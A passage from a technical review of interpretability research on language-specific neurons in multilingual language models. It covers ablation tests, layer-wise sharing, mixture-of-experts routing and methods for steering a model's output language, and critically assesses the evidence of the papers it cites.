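English selectivity was indistinguishable from zero in 12 of the 17 models. It was clearly positive in the other five: Qwen3-0.6B, Ministral-8B, Gemma-2-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. So only those five show what neuroscientists call a double dissociation, in which each lesion selectively damages its own function.

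Chinese may simply be more fragile in these models, so that any ablation hurts it more than English. This would inflate Chinese selectivity and lower English selectivity by the same amount. Adding the two cancels it out, as you can see by rearranging the terms:

$$\big[\Delta_{zh}(N_{zh}) - \Delta_{en}(N_{zh})\big] + \big[\Delta_{en}(N_{en}) - \Delta_{zh}(N_{en})\big]$$
$$= \big[\Delta_{zh}(N_{zh}) - \Delta_{zh}(N_{en})\big] + \big[\Delta_{en}(N_{en}) - \Delta_{en}(N_{zh})\big].$$

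The second line compares the two ablations on the same language, so extra fragility cancels out if it adds equally to both. This sum, the interaction, was positive in all 17 models, which makes it the most reliable result of the audit. It means that, on balance, each set of neurons matters more for its own language than the other set does.

The weak result for English may be partly due to the method. Gradient times activation gives a low score to any neuron with an activation near zero, so it will tend to miss neurons that are inactive on English but active on other text. Even if it found them, zeroing them on English text would do little. Wu and colleagues suggest adding mean ablation.

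They also repeated the test in nine of the models, ranking neurons by the difference in activation. Chinese selectivity was significant in only seven of the nine, the same number as for English selectivity. They describe this as a reversal of the asymmetry, but the counts are equal, so it is safer to say the asymmetry disappeared.

The test is also small. The confidence intervals come from resampling the 12 test sentences per language, so they don't show how much the results would change if different sentences were used to select the neurons. With only two languages, a "Chinese neuron" could equally be a neuron for Chinese characters, for East Asian languages, or for anything other than English.

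### A checklist for claims of specificity

When a paper claims that a set of neurons is specific to a language or domain, it is worth checking the following:

- **Replacement value:** Does the damage appear both with zero and with the average over other languages? If only one works, the neurons may matter by staying silent, or the replacement may be adding a false signal.
- **Full grid:** Did the researchers test every set of neurons on every language, including English and the target's closest relatives? Look for the worst-hit other language as well as the average.
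- **Size of the effect:** Does the paper give the raw damage beside any ratio or combined score?
- **Room to fall:** Did the intact model score well above guessing, or above the bottom of the scale, in every language?
- **Matched controls:** Did random neurons from the same layers, in the same number and shifted equally far, do much less harm?
- **Second test:** Does the result hold on another kind of text or task, and with another way of ranking the neurons?

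## Language neurons and what languages share

A multilingual model uses mostly the same weights for all its languages, and language neurons are the exception. Most studies find them in the first and last layers. The model's internal states for a sentence and its translation are most alike in the middle layers. Researchers disagree about what the middle layers do, and about how exclusive the neurons in the first and last layers are to one language.

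### The layer pattern

Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, measured both halves of this pattern on the same text. They ran 100 Bible verses in each of nine languages through BLOOM-7B1, the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, and averaged each neuron's activity over a verse. They compared verses by the cosine similarity of these averages, which is 1 when two sets of activities point in the same direction. Writing $\bar S$ for average similarity, they computed two scores for each layer:

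$$\text{language score} = \bar S(\text{same language, different verses}) - \bar S(\text{different languages, different verses})$$

$$\text{meaning score} = \bar S(\text{different languages, same verse}) - \bar S(\text{different languages, different verses})$$

The first and last layers had high language scores and low meaning scores, and the middle layers had the reverse. The neurons that Zeng and colleagues linked to single languages were also mostly in the first and last few layers. During training, the language score and the number of language neurons fell, while the meaning score rose. The model also got better at reading a story in one language and picking the right ending in English. Larger BLOOM models had lower language scores and higher meaning scores than smaller ones, and LLaMA-2 gave similar results.

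Other studies find language neurons in somewhat different places. In Mistral, Zhao and colleagues detected fewer neurons in the attention blocks of the middle layers, but about the same number in the feed-forward blocks across layers. Their method does not compare languages, so the steady feed-forward count may include many neurons needed for every language.

Gurgurov and colleagues found very few language neurons near the input. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, LAPE placed most of them in layers 17 to 28, with only small peaks around layers 3–4 and 8–9. Mistral Nemo and two Aya Expanse models showed the same pattern. In LLaMA-2-70B, by contrast, Tang and colleagues had found over a thousand French neurons in the second layer alone. The cause of the difference is hard to identify because Gurgurov and colleagues used newer models, three times as many languages and a different corpus.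 The concentration of language neurons near the output is a more dependable finding than the concentration near the input.

### Three accounts of the middle layers

Zeng and colleagues think that the early layers convert text into a shared representation of meaning and the late layers convert it back into words. Zhao and colleagues make the stronger claim that the model translates the question into English and reasons in English. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) summarise a third account, in which the middle layers work with concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, because English dominates the training data.

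The English account started when Zhao and colleagues decoded the vector at each layer into words as if it came from the final layer, a technique known as the logit lens. For non-English questions, the decoded tokens were mostly non-English in the first layers, mostly English in the middle layers, and mostly non-English again in the last layers.

This fits the third account just as well. The logit lens always outputs a token, and if the model's concept of largeness lies a little nearer to "big" than to the French "grand", the lens will output "big" even though the model hasn't translated anything. Zhao and colleagues found that Chinese takes over the role of English in Chinese LLaMA, a version of LLaMA with extra Chinese training. Both accounts predict this too.

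#### Ablating one stage at a time

Zhao and colleagues divide a model's processing into four parts: understanding the question in the first layers, reasoning in English through attention in the middle layers, supplying knowledge from many languages through feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, and writing the answer in the last layers. They tested each part by ablating the neurons detected there and comparing the damage in English with the average damage in five other languages.

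The evidence for the first part is good. On the reading test XQuAD, ablating the neurons in the first layers lowered scores in the other languages by 7.9 points in Vicuna and 7.4 in Mistral, but lowered English scores by less than one point. Ablating random neurons from the same layers did almost no harm.

The evidence for the last part is weak. Ablating the neurons in the last layers lowered the non-English summarisation score from 26.8 to 25.7 in Vicuna and from 25.8 to 24.3 in Mistral. Ablating the neurons in every layer reduced both scores to below 0.4, so most of that drop came from outside the layers that supposedly generate the answer. The feed-forward result is also small, with losses of 2.0 and 2.4 points on the commonsense quiz in the other languages and almost none in English.

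The reasoning experiment matters most for the English account. These are the changes in accuracy on school mathematics problems, in percentage points:

| Neurons ablated | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, other languages | Mistral, English | Mistral, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected, middle layers | −13.2 | −9.8 | −7.8 | −7.9 |
| Random, middle layers | −2.0 | −1.0 | −6.8 | −2.3 |
| Detected, everywhere except middle attention | −1.4 | −5.4 | +0.2 | −8.0 |

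In Mistral, ablating the detected neurons lowered performance in English by only 1.0 point more than ablating random neurons from the middle layers, but lowered it in the other languages by 5.6 points more. So the detected neurons in that model matter mainly for the other languages, which you would not expect of neurons used for reasoning in English.

In Vicuna, ablating the detected neurons harmed English far more than ablating random ones, and on the commonsense quiz this was true in both models. Ablating the detected neurons in middle attention lowered the English score by 24.1 points in Vicuna and 10.1 in Mistral, while ablating random neurons in the middle layers lowered it by less than two. The detected neurons clearly matter for English, but if all languages share a neutral space, damaging that space should hurt English too. The ablations therefore support the idea that languages share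 a space in the middle layers, but they don't show whether that space is English or neutral.

#### Tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) provides better evidence on this question. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues trained a substitute for the feed-forward blocks of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose units, called features, are easier to interpret than neurons. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and traced which features led to the answer.

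The same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages. Separate features tracked the language of the prompt and helped select "big", "grand" or the Chinese equivalent. When the researchers replaced the feature for opposites with the one for synonyms, the answer changed to a synonym in all three languages. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. The model was therefore combining a shared concept with a separate signal for the output language, and it did not need to translate the question into English first.

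English still had an advantage. The shared features for largeness acted more directly on the English output words, and the other languages depended more on the features that track language. This is close to the third account, with English as the default output. But the test covered only one-word answers to simple prompts, and a model might still rely on English for a long chain of reasoning.

#### Shared grammar

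Sharing also extends to grammar, at least where languages have the same grammatical feature. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose a verb ending to match the subject, in 29 languages and five model families. They looked at attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, rather than neurons. They ran the model on a prompt with one pronoun, copied in the output of a single head from a run with another pronoun, and measured how far this restored the other verb form. They repeated this for every head to map which ones matter, then compared the maps between languages.

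The 24 languages that mark person and number on the verb had similar maps, and the maps of the four that don't, such as Chinese, were less similar to them. English was closer to the first group in the third person singular, the only form where it adds an ending. All the prompts follow a drill format that names the task, so some of the shared heads may just be responding to the format. That can't explain the whole result, because the languages without verb endings had the same kind of prompt.

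### Language remains readable in every layer

In October 2026, Martins and Dunn reported evidence against the idea that a model's middle layers are language-neutral. They took sentence vectors from each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, Meta's 1-billion-parameter model, and trained a simple classifier to identify which of about 200 languages a sentence was in. The classifier's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.91 in the first layer and never fell below 0.88. Scores in the middle layers were as high as in the last one.

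Martins and Dunn also compared parallel Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences with the average vector for each language. In layers 1, 8 and 16, at least 98% of the sentences were closest to their own language's average. They conclude that language is the main factor organising the vector space, even in the middle layers.

The first result is solid for this one small model, but the conclusion goes further than the second test allows. Take an invented space with only two dimensions, one for meaning and one for language:

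| Sentence | Meaning | Language |
|---|---|---|
| "The cat sleeps", in French | 3 | 1 |
| "The cat sleeps", in English | 3 | −1 |
| "The train is late", in French | −3 | 1 |
| "The train is late", in English | −3 | −1 |

Meaning affects these vectors more than language does. The two versions of the cat sentence have a cosine similarity of 0.8, while the two French sentences have one of −0.8. But the average French vector is (0, 1) and the average English vector is (0, −1), because averaging over sentences cancels their meanings. Every sentence is closest to its own language's average, so the test gives 100%. A classifier that used only the sign of the second number would also be right every time.

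Zeng and colleagues' scores for this space are 0.2 for language and 1.8 for meaning, as in a typical middle layer. A space can therefore align translations closely and still make the language easy to identify. Martins and Dunn say their results don't rule out language-neutral concepts in the middle layers.

The scarcity of language neurons in the middle layers is also compatible with this. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so a language signal that an early layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it, even if no neuron in the middle layers fires to maintain it. A classifier can therefore detect the signal in layer 8 even if ablating every neuron in that layer would leave it intact.

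However, the language signal in the middle layers reflects context as well as spelling. Martins and Dunn collected sentences that are correct in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" (this document will be published this week). They put an unambiguous sentence before each one and measured only the vectors of the ambiguous sentence. The earlier sentence shifted those vectors relative to the language averages, and the shift was much larger in the middle layers than in the first and last layers.

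### A shared core and single-language regions

Some ablation studies look for shared components directly. In *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2 further on six languages and scored its individual weights, not its neurons. Each weight's score was its value times its gradient, summed over the six languages. Zeroing the top 3% of weights in each matrix of the 7B model raised its perplexity on Arabic from 6.8 to about 127,000, while zeroing a random 3% raised it only to 7.9. With the top weights zeroed, perplexity exceeded 40,000 in all eleven languages they list, so these weights are necessary for all of them.

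Zhang and colleagues tested whether this core is shared by zeroing the top 1% of weights and then training the damaged model on Chinese alone. This training also repaired the model's English, but only when the zeroed weights were allowed to change. In that case, 2,000 samples brought Chinese perplexity down to 6.1 and English perplexity to 14.4, close to its original 14.0. When those weights were held at zero, the model needed 200,000 samples to reach 6.2 in Chinese, and its English perplexity was still about 5,300.

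It is less clear that the core is linguistic, as Zhang and colleagues call it. It includes a few dimensions of the residual stream that the whole computation depends on. In the 13B model, resetting one weight in one of these dimensions raised perplexity from 5.9 to about 83,000. Removing the most important dimension from the attention and feed-forward matrices raised it to 5,218, but when the researchers spared the two most extreme dimensions, removing the next most important one raised it only to 11.1. Removing ten dimensions destroyed the model whether or not those two were spared, so they don't fully explain the damage. A model in this state can't do anything with text, so its collapse is little evidence that the core is specific to language.

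#### Regions for single languages

To find weights for one language, Zhang and colleagues took the top 1% for each of the six languages and discarded any that also appeared among the top or bottom 1% for another. These are the perplexities of LLaMA-2-7B after they zeroed the Russian set:

| Language | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 12.1 | 41.4 | ×3.4 |
| Ukrainian | 9.4 | 22.6 | ×2.4 |
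| Italian | 14.9 | 16.3 | ×1.10 |
| Arabic | 6.8 | 7.1 | ×1.04 |
| Japanese | 10.9 | 11.1 | ×1.02 |

Among the eleven languages tested, Italian suffered the most damage after Russian and Ukrainian. The damage was much smaller and more selective than the collapse from removing the core. The result also shows how the choice of languages hides sharing. Ukrainian wasn't among the six languages used for selection, so the selection couldn't exclude weights that Ukrainian shares with Russian.

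Their result on exam questions is weaker than it looks. Removing the Arabic region lowered accuracy on an Arabic exam from 25.6% to 1.5%, counting only questions whose correct answer was not option A. But the model's average probability for A rose from 0.36 to 0.64, and a model that mostly answers A will get most of those questions wrong regardless of its ability. The accuracy before removal was also close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

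Ablating neurons that stand out for one language doesn't always damage only that language, either. When Zeng and colleagues zeroed BLOOM's Arabic neurons, Arabic perplexity rose by 309%, but every other language's rose by at least 47%. Perplexity in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese rose more when the Arabic neurons were zeroed than when each language's own neurons were. French perplexity, for example, rose by 49% without the Arabic neurons and by 20% without the French ones. The Arabic set is large, at 9.4% of the model's neurons, but ablating a random 10% raised perplexity by only 10–13%. Many of the neurons that are most active for Arabic must also help the model process other languages.

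#### Comparing the lesions with brain data

Cui and colleagues asked whether the shared and language-specific weights also matter for predicting brain activity. They used brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* for about 100 minutes in their native English, Chinese or French. For each person, they fitted a linear model that predicts activity across the cortex from a language model's final-layer vectors. They scored it by the correlation between predicted and measured activity on held-out parts of the recording.

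Zeroing the shared weights lowered this correlation by 60% on average across six language models. In Qwen2.5-7B, it also nearly erased the separation between the three languages' vectors. The silhouette coefficient, which is near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, fell from 0.43 to 0.06. Zeroing the weights for one language had smaller effects and left the clusters separate. In the paper's example model, an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, the correlation fell most for native speakers of the language whose weights were zeroed. Zeroing the English weights also affected the correlation more for French speakers than for Chinese speakers, and zeroing the French weights affected it more for English speakers than for Chinese speakers.

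The matched effects are more informative because the shared lesion had destroyed Qwen2.5-7B's ability to predict text, and vectors from a broken model should predict almost anything worse. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest comparing lesions that damage the model's predictions equally. About 40% of the correlation survived, so some of the score may come from simple properties of the text that don't require a working language model.

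### How much languages overlap

Estimates of how many neurons languages share range from almost none to almost all, depending on the selection rule and on what the figure counts:

| Selection rule | What the figure counts | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| LAPE | Neurons common to Chinese and Japanese | About 25% |
| Average precision | Neurons common to any two languages | Under 5% |
| Overlap of activation distributions | Chinese neurons shared with at least one other language | 93% |
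| Z-score above 2, nine languages | Neurons common to any two languages | 0% |

Kojima and colleagues selected neurons by average precision, which heavily penalises neurons shared between languages. A neuron that responds equally to Chinese and Japanese and to nothing else scores only about 0.5 for either language, so it is unlikely to be selected.

Zeng and colleagues' rule excludes shared neurons completely. For each neuron, they measure how strongly it contributes to the similarity of texts in each of nine languages, and express each value as a number of standard deviations from the neuron's average. A language gets the neuron if its value exceeds 2. If $k$ languages share the neuron equally and the other $9-k$ don't use it, each of the $k$ gets

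$$z = \sqrt{\frac{9-k}{k}} .$$

That is 2.83 for one language, 1.87 for two and 1.41 for three. No neuron can pass the threshold for two of the nine languages, even with unequal values, so the zero in the table follows from arithmetic and isn't evidence about BLOOM. A neuron that serves French, Spanish and Portuguese equally doesn't count as a language neuron. This probably helps explain why those languages have only 7,000 to 14,000 neurons each in BLOOM, while Arabic and Vietnamese have about 46,000.

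*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* allows a neuron to belong to several languages, because it labels the neuron with every language in the smaller group. In Llama-3.1-8B, it ties about 400 neurons to Chinese. Of these, 232 belong to Chinese and Japanese alone, and another 78 belong to Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese. Chinese therefore shares at least 77% of its neurons with Japanese, compared with 25% under LAPE. LAPE misses many such neurons because it doesn't account for how strongly they fire.

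Related languages don't always share this much. French and Spanish share 129 neurons with each other and no other language, only about 13% of the French total and 15% of the Spanish. The paper attributes the overlap between Chinese and Japanese to their shared characters, which is plausible because they are the only two of its seven languages that use them. But with only seven languages, the paper can't separate the effect of shared characters from the effect of which languages it included. Adding Cantonese or Korean might have changed the groups.

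#### What 21 languages add

Gurgurov and colleagues ran LAPE on a much wider set of languages and found that close relatives with the same alphabet share most of their neurons. Swedish and Danish overlapped, as did Dutch and Afrikaans, which shared 250 neurons (76% of the Dutch total and 59% of the Afrikaans total). Languages in other scripts had more neurons and shared few of them with languages in the Latin alphabet. Hindi had 781 and Chinese had 681, compared with about 330 to 420 for each of the four Germanic languages above.

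LAPE's selection rule offers a simpler explanation than their suggestion that complex writing systems need dedicated neurons. A neuron that responds to Latin letters fires for many of the 21 languages, so its entropy is high and LAPE rejects it, while a neuron that responds to Tibetan letters fires only for Tibetan and gets a nearly perfect score. Even if the model used equally many neurons for each script, LAPE would find more for the scripts that only one language in the set uses. Verma and colleagues' experiments with romanised text also suggest that script matters, because the same language in another script got mostly different neurons.

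Script alone can't explain how many language-specific neurons a language has, since Vietnamese has as many as Arabic in BLOOM despite using the Latin alphabet. The reason may be its many accented letters, or its vocabulary and grammar.

### Experts in place of neurons

Mixture-of-experts models make it easier to see which parts languages share and which are separate. In each layer, they replace the single feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Researchers can record which experts each language uses and switch off an expert by stopping the router from choosing it.

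Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, compared how four mixture-of-experts models routed English sentences and their translations. The routing differed greatly in the first and last layers but only slightly in the middle. The better a model performed in a language, the more its middle layers routed that language like English. Bambara, in which the models performed very poorly, was routed very differently from English in every layer.

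The pattern had exceptions. OLMoE, which was trained on English, showed it only for languages it handles fairly well, such as French and Chinese. Phi-3.5-MoE sent text in all languages to the same few experts in its first layer, and Bandarkar and colleagues could not explain why.

They also looked for experts that specialise in non-English text and others that specialise in mathematics or medicine. An expert counted as specialised if its share of tokens was at least 30 percentage points higher on that kind of text than on general English text. No expert specialised in both non-English text and a subject. This suggests a clean separation between languages and subjects, although few experts met the threshold at all. In GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model, only nine mathematics experts in the middle layers met it.

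#### Switching experts off

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, ran the most informative ablation. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. They called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than a set share of its use, and blocked each language's exclusive experts in the early, middle or late layers. The model then solved school mathematics problems in that language. "Right language" is a score for how consistently the answers were in the language of the question:

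| Experts blocked | Accuracy, average of 8 languages | Right language, average | Accuracy, Swahili | Accuracy, French | Right language, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 90.9 | 54.8 | 86.4 | 88.0 |
| Early layers | 73.1 | 92.0 | 6.8 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| Middle layers | 83.6 | 90.6 | 48.0 | 86.4 | 88.4 |
| Late layers | 78.4 | 56.9 | 20.4 | 88.0 | 3.6 |

The French results show that the model's ability to solve French problems is separate from its ability to answer in French. Without its late French experts, it solved slightly more French problems than before but almost never kept its answers in French. Without its early Swahili experts, it misread Swahili problems and failed nearly all of them, though it still answered in Swahili. Blocking other languages' experts instead made little difference in either case.

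This is the most direct support for the idea that early layers handle the input language and late layers handle the output language. It is also stronger than Zhao and colleagues' evidence on the last layers, perhaps because their summarisation score poorly measured whether the model kept to the right language.

The null result for the middle layers is less certain. Those layers contain fewer exclusive experts, so blocking all of these experts removes less of the model than it does in the early or late layers, and Chen and colleagues did not compare equal numbers of experts. Bandarkar and colleagues offer some independent support for the result. They could switch off many of the experts for non-English text in the middle layers without much harm, but doing so in the early and late layers caused a large drop in performance.

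English and Chinese have the most exclusive experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, whereas LAPE usually finds the fewest neurons for English. This may be because developers often penalise a router for overusing some experts during training, so if much of the training text is English, the router learns to assign many experts exclusively to English. The number of components tied to a language therefore depends on the architecture as well as the language.

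#### Sending other languages to English experts

If models do poorly in weaker languages because too little of the text in those languages is routed to the shared experts, routing more of it there should help. Bandarkar and colleagues raised the router's preference for the middle-layer experts that a model uses for mathematics in English, then tested the model in ten other languages. Average accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9% to 71.5% in GPT-OSS-20B. Gains on medical questions were 0.7 to 1.0 points. Extending the change slightly beyond the middle layers lowered accuracy.

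Chen and colleagues got a similar average gain of 1.9 points by steering six languages towards experts associated with English, again only in the middle layers. Swahili gained 7.2 points and the other five gained 0.8 on average. Steering towards Chinese experts helped less overall, but it raised Japanese by 0.8 points, while steering towards English experts had no effect on Japanese.

These gains fit the idea that a model's middle layers are shared across languages but work poorly for some of them. However, the gains are only one or two points, and Bandarkar and colleagues tuned the strength of the change and the choice of experts separately for each model, which can exaggerate gains this small. Most of the gap between strong and weak languages remained.

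## Steering the output language

Steering uses language neurons to choose which language a model writes in, without changing its weights. It also tests whether the neurons are sufficient as well as necessary, for example whether turning on the Japanese neurons makes the model answer a German question in Japanese.

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Suppress the neurons of the source language, normally the language of the prompt, by setting them to zero or to their average over other languages.
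2. Push the neurons of the target language to a value typical of text in that language, and keep doing so while the model writes.
3. Run an automatic language identifier on the output, and check separately whether the text makes sense and does what the prompt asked.

If a neuron belongs to both languages, the first two steps conflict. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* gives priority to the target language.

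The first results on large decoders date from 2024. Tang and colleagues raised the share of LLaMA-2-70B's answers that were in Indonesian, the intended language, from 40% to 99%. Kojima and colleagues, starting from an empty prompt, got the intended language about 90% of the time in small multilingual models but only 36% of the time in Llama-2-7B. Later work suggests that the main difficulty is getting a mostly English model to stop writing in English.

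### Adding to an activation or replacing it

Let $\bar a_j^{T}$ be neuron $j$'s average gate activation on text in the target language $T$. Tang and colleagues replaced the neuron's activation with this average, and Kojima and colleagues used the median. Gurgurov and colleagues add the average instead:

$$\text{replacement: } a_j \leftarrow \bar a_j^{T}, \qquad \text{addition: } a_j \leftarrow a_j + \bar a_j^{T}.$$

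Suppose a neuron averages 1.0 on Japanese and has activations of 0.1, 0.4 and −0.2 at three positions in a German prompt. Replacing these activations with the Japanese average gives 1.0 at all three positions, which erases the differences between them. Adding the average instead gives 1.1, 1.4 and 0.8, which preserves the differences. Gurgurov and colleagues call their method "language arithmetics" because it adds such averages and also multiplies the activations of the source language's neurons by zero.

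With either method, the size and direction of the push still vary with the text, because the gate's second factor multiplies the new activation.

To compare the methods, Gurgurov and colleagues translated six simple questions, such as "How are you today?", into 21 languages and tried to make Llama-3.1-8B answer each in every other language. These are the percentages of answers in the intended language, with LAPE neurons selected at the 5% cut-off:

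| Change to the target's neurons | Target's neurons only | Source's neurons also zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Add the average on the target language | 43.3 | 55.4 |
| Add the average on the target minus that on the other 20 languages | 37.5 | 51.2 |
| Replace with the average on the target language | 32.8 | 42.8 |

Zeroing the source language's neurons adds 10 to 14 points whichever method you use. Selecting more neurons also helps, since the best combination reaches only 42.3% at the usual 1% cut-off. Results differ greatly between languages, which the averages don't show. Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German were fairly easy targets, while languages that are probably rare in the training data gave inconsistent results. The test checks only which language the answers are in, and Gurgurov and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study the quality of the answers closely.

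In another experiment, Gurgurov and colleagues suppressed the neurons of one major language after another while the model answered 70 English questions. When they suppressed the English neurons, the model gave some answers in Spanish, French or Russian. When they suppressed the French neurons as well, it mostly answered in Russian. They see this as a built-in order of fallback languages.

However, setting the neurons to zero didn't have this effect. They had to be set to −1 in Llama-3.1-8B and −2.5 in Mistral Nemo. These negative values reverse a neuron's usual contribution rather than switching it off, and −1 is far below anything Llama's activation function produces by itself. The order of the fallback languages may depend as much on this intervention as on the model's own tendencies.

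### What amplification costs

*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* covers 18 languages and six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs families. It compares several activation values for the target language's neurons. The best were each neuron's maximum and median over a set of sentences in that language, which both had success rates of about 90% or more. Values taken from the prompt being steered worked less well.

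That rate doesn't refer to generated text. It comes from sentences such as "Dublin is the capital city of", for which the dataset lists the answer in each language. For each sentence, the test computes

$$\delta = \log p(\text{answer in the target language}) - \log p(\text{answer in the source language})$$

with and without steering, and counts a success if $\delta$ rises at all. Suppose the intact model gives the English answer a probability of 0.60 and the Chinese one 0.0001. If steering raises the Chinese answer to 0.0002, the test records a success, though the model is still 3,000 times as likely to write the English answer.

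The study's own results show that this criterion for success is lenient. When the prompts were in Indonesian, setting the English neurons to zero counted as successful steering towards English in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. This is probably because these neurons have slightly negative values on Indonesian text, so setting them to zero increases them slightly.

Translation is a better test. The same study asked models to translate English sentences "into the target language", without saying which one, and amplified the target's neurons. It then repeated the test with the language named. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, from 0 to 100:

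| Model and target | Not named, intact | Not named, steered | Named, intact | Named, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B, Indonesian | 0.5 | 26.9 | 30.0 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Turkish | 0.7 | 26.0 | 23.6 | 28.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Portuguese | 0.4 | 12.9 | 44.8 | 43.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, French | 0.6 | 4.5 | 41.9 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Tamil | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

For Indonesian, steering recovers most of what you'd get by naming the language in the prompt, and for Turkish it does slightly better than naming it. Steering recovers much less in Gemma 2 9B, although that model translates well when told the language. Qwen can barely translate into Tamil, and turning on its Tamil neurons doesn't fix that. When the prompt already names the language, steering usually changes little or makes the translation worse.

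The side effects on other tasks depend on which language's neurons you amplify. Amplifying the neurons for the prompt's own language changed average accuracy by at most 1.3 points on tests of regional knowledge, pronoun resolution, and cause and effect. Steering means amplifying another language's neurons, which lowered average accuracy by 3.4 to 7.2 points on pronoun resolution and 1.4 to 6.0 points on cause and effect, and changed it by about a point or less on regional knowledge. Some of the loss may show that the steering works, since the correct answers were still in the prompt's language.

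Gurgurov and colleagues report more positive results, with neutral effects or gains of up to 10–20% for most language pairs on translation, question answering and two other tasks. Gains were unusually large for Hindi and Urdu, and they suggest that neurons with several functions may be responsible. But on XNLI, which has three possible labels, the intact Llama model scored 29% in Hindi and 13% in Urdu, below the 33% expected from guessing. The model must often have given no valid label, so an intervention that only restored the expected format would look like a large improvement.

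### Leaving English and returning to it

A model's English neurons don't all do the same job. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* splits the ones it finds in Llama-3.1-8B by the sign of their average activation on English text. It then uses each group, together with the other language's neurons, to switch between English and six other languages on 400 text samples per language. The table shows the share of outputs in the intended language:

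| English neurons used | From English to another language | From another language to English |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by LAPE | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Positive average on English | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Negative average on English | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Negative average, cut to the size of the positive group | 0.76 | 0.43 |

Neurons with positive average activations work well for switching the output into English but hardly at all for switching it out of English. LAPE, which counts only positive activations, finds neurons with the same limitation. Switching out of English requires the neurons with negative average activations. Cutting this group to 68 neurons makes no difference, so its advantage doesn't come from its size.

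This fits the ablation results for English, where many of the neurons labelled English turned out to signal that a text is in another language. Turning them up makes the model more likely to leave English. Switching off the neurons that fire for English only removes a signal that the model may not need to continue in its default language. This would also explain why Gurgurov and colleagues, who used LAPE, had to push the activations of their English neurons so far below zero.

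These models often answer in English even when the prompt is in another language, so the high scores for switching into English overstate the effect of steering.

An appendix repeats the test on three models and adds the neurons that several languages share:

| Model and direction | LAPE | Single-language neurons | Single-language and shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B, from English | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
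| Llama-3.1-8B, from English | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-4B, from English | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| SmolLM3-3B, into Chinese | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, into Chinese | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-4B, into Chinese | 0.96 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

Leaving out the neurons that Chinese shares with other languages, mainly Japanese, makes the Chinese set more specific but nearly useless for steering Llama into Chinese. Strict specificity is therefore the wrong criterion for choosing neurons to control the output language.

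### A single direction in the residual stream

Neurons aren't the only way to switch the language. A simpler method, called difference-in-means or DiffMean, works on the residual stream. You average the model's vectors at one layer over text in each language, subtract the source's average from the target's, and add the result while the model writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\frac{\bar h^{T} - \bar h^{S}}{\lVert \bar h^{T} - \bar h^{S} \rVert_2}.$$

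Here $h$ is the vector at one position, $S$ is the source language and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. The method applies the same shift at every position and doesn't require deciding which neurons count as Japanese.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that Gurgurov also led, compares this method with LAPE neurons and several others. It has 70 open-ended questions in 32 languages, translated by machine and corrected by native speakers. Each question in each language can be paired with any target language, which gives 2,240 cases per target. The benchmark uses two measures:

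- **Right language** is the percentage of answers that fastText, a language identifier, assigns to the target language.
- **Relevance** comes from a small Qwen model, which grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 for content and coherence. Its instructions tell it to ignore which language the answer is in.

The steering score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. The comparison also includes two prompts without steering. One adds an instruction in English, such as "Respond in German", and the other adds it in the target language.

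| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: right language | Relevance | Score | Aya-Expanse-8B: right language | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in English | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 | 94.7 | 87.5 | 90.2 |
| Instruction in target language | 53.5 | 90.4 | 67.3 | 90.6 | 92.4 | 88.9 |
| Difference in means | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 80.7 | 92.1 | 83.1 |
| LAPE neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 91.3 | 82.1 | 84.2 |
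| Weights of a language classifier | 34.0 | 85.2 | 48.6 | 8.6 | 93.8 | 15.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder, difference in means | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 | – | – | – |

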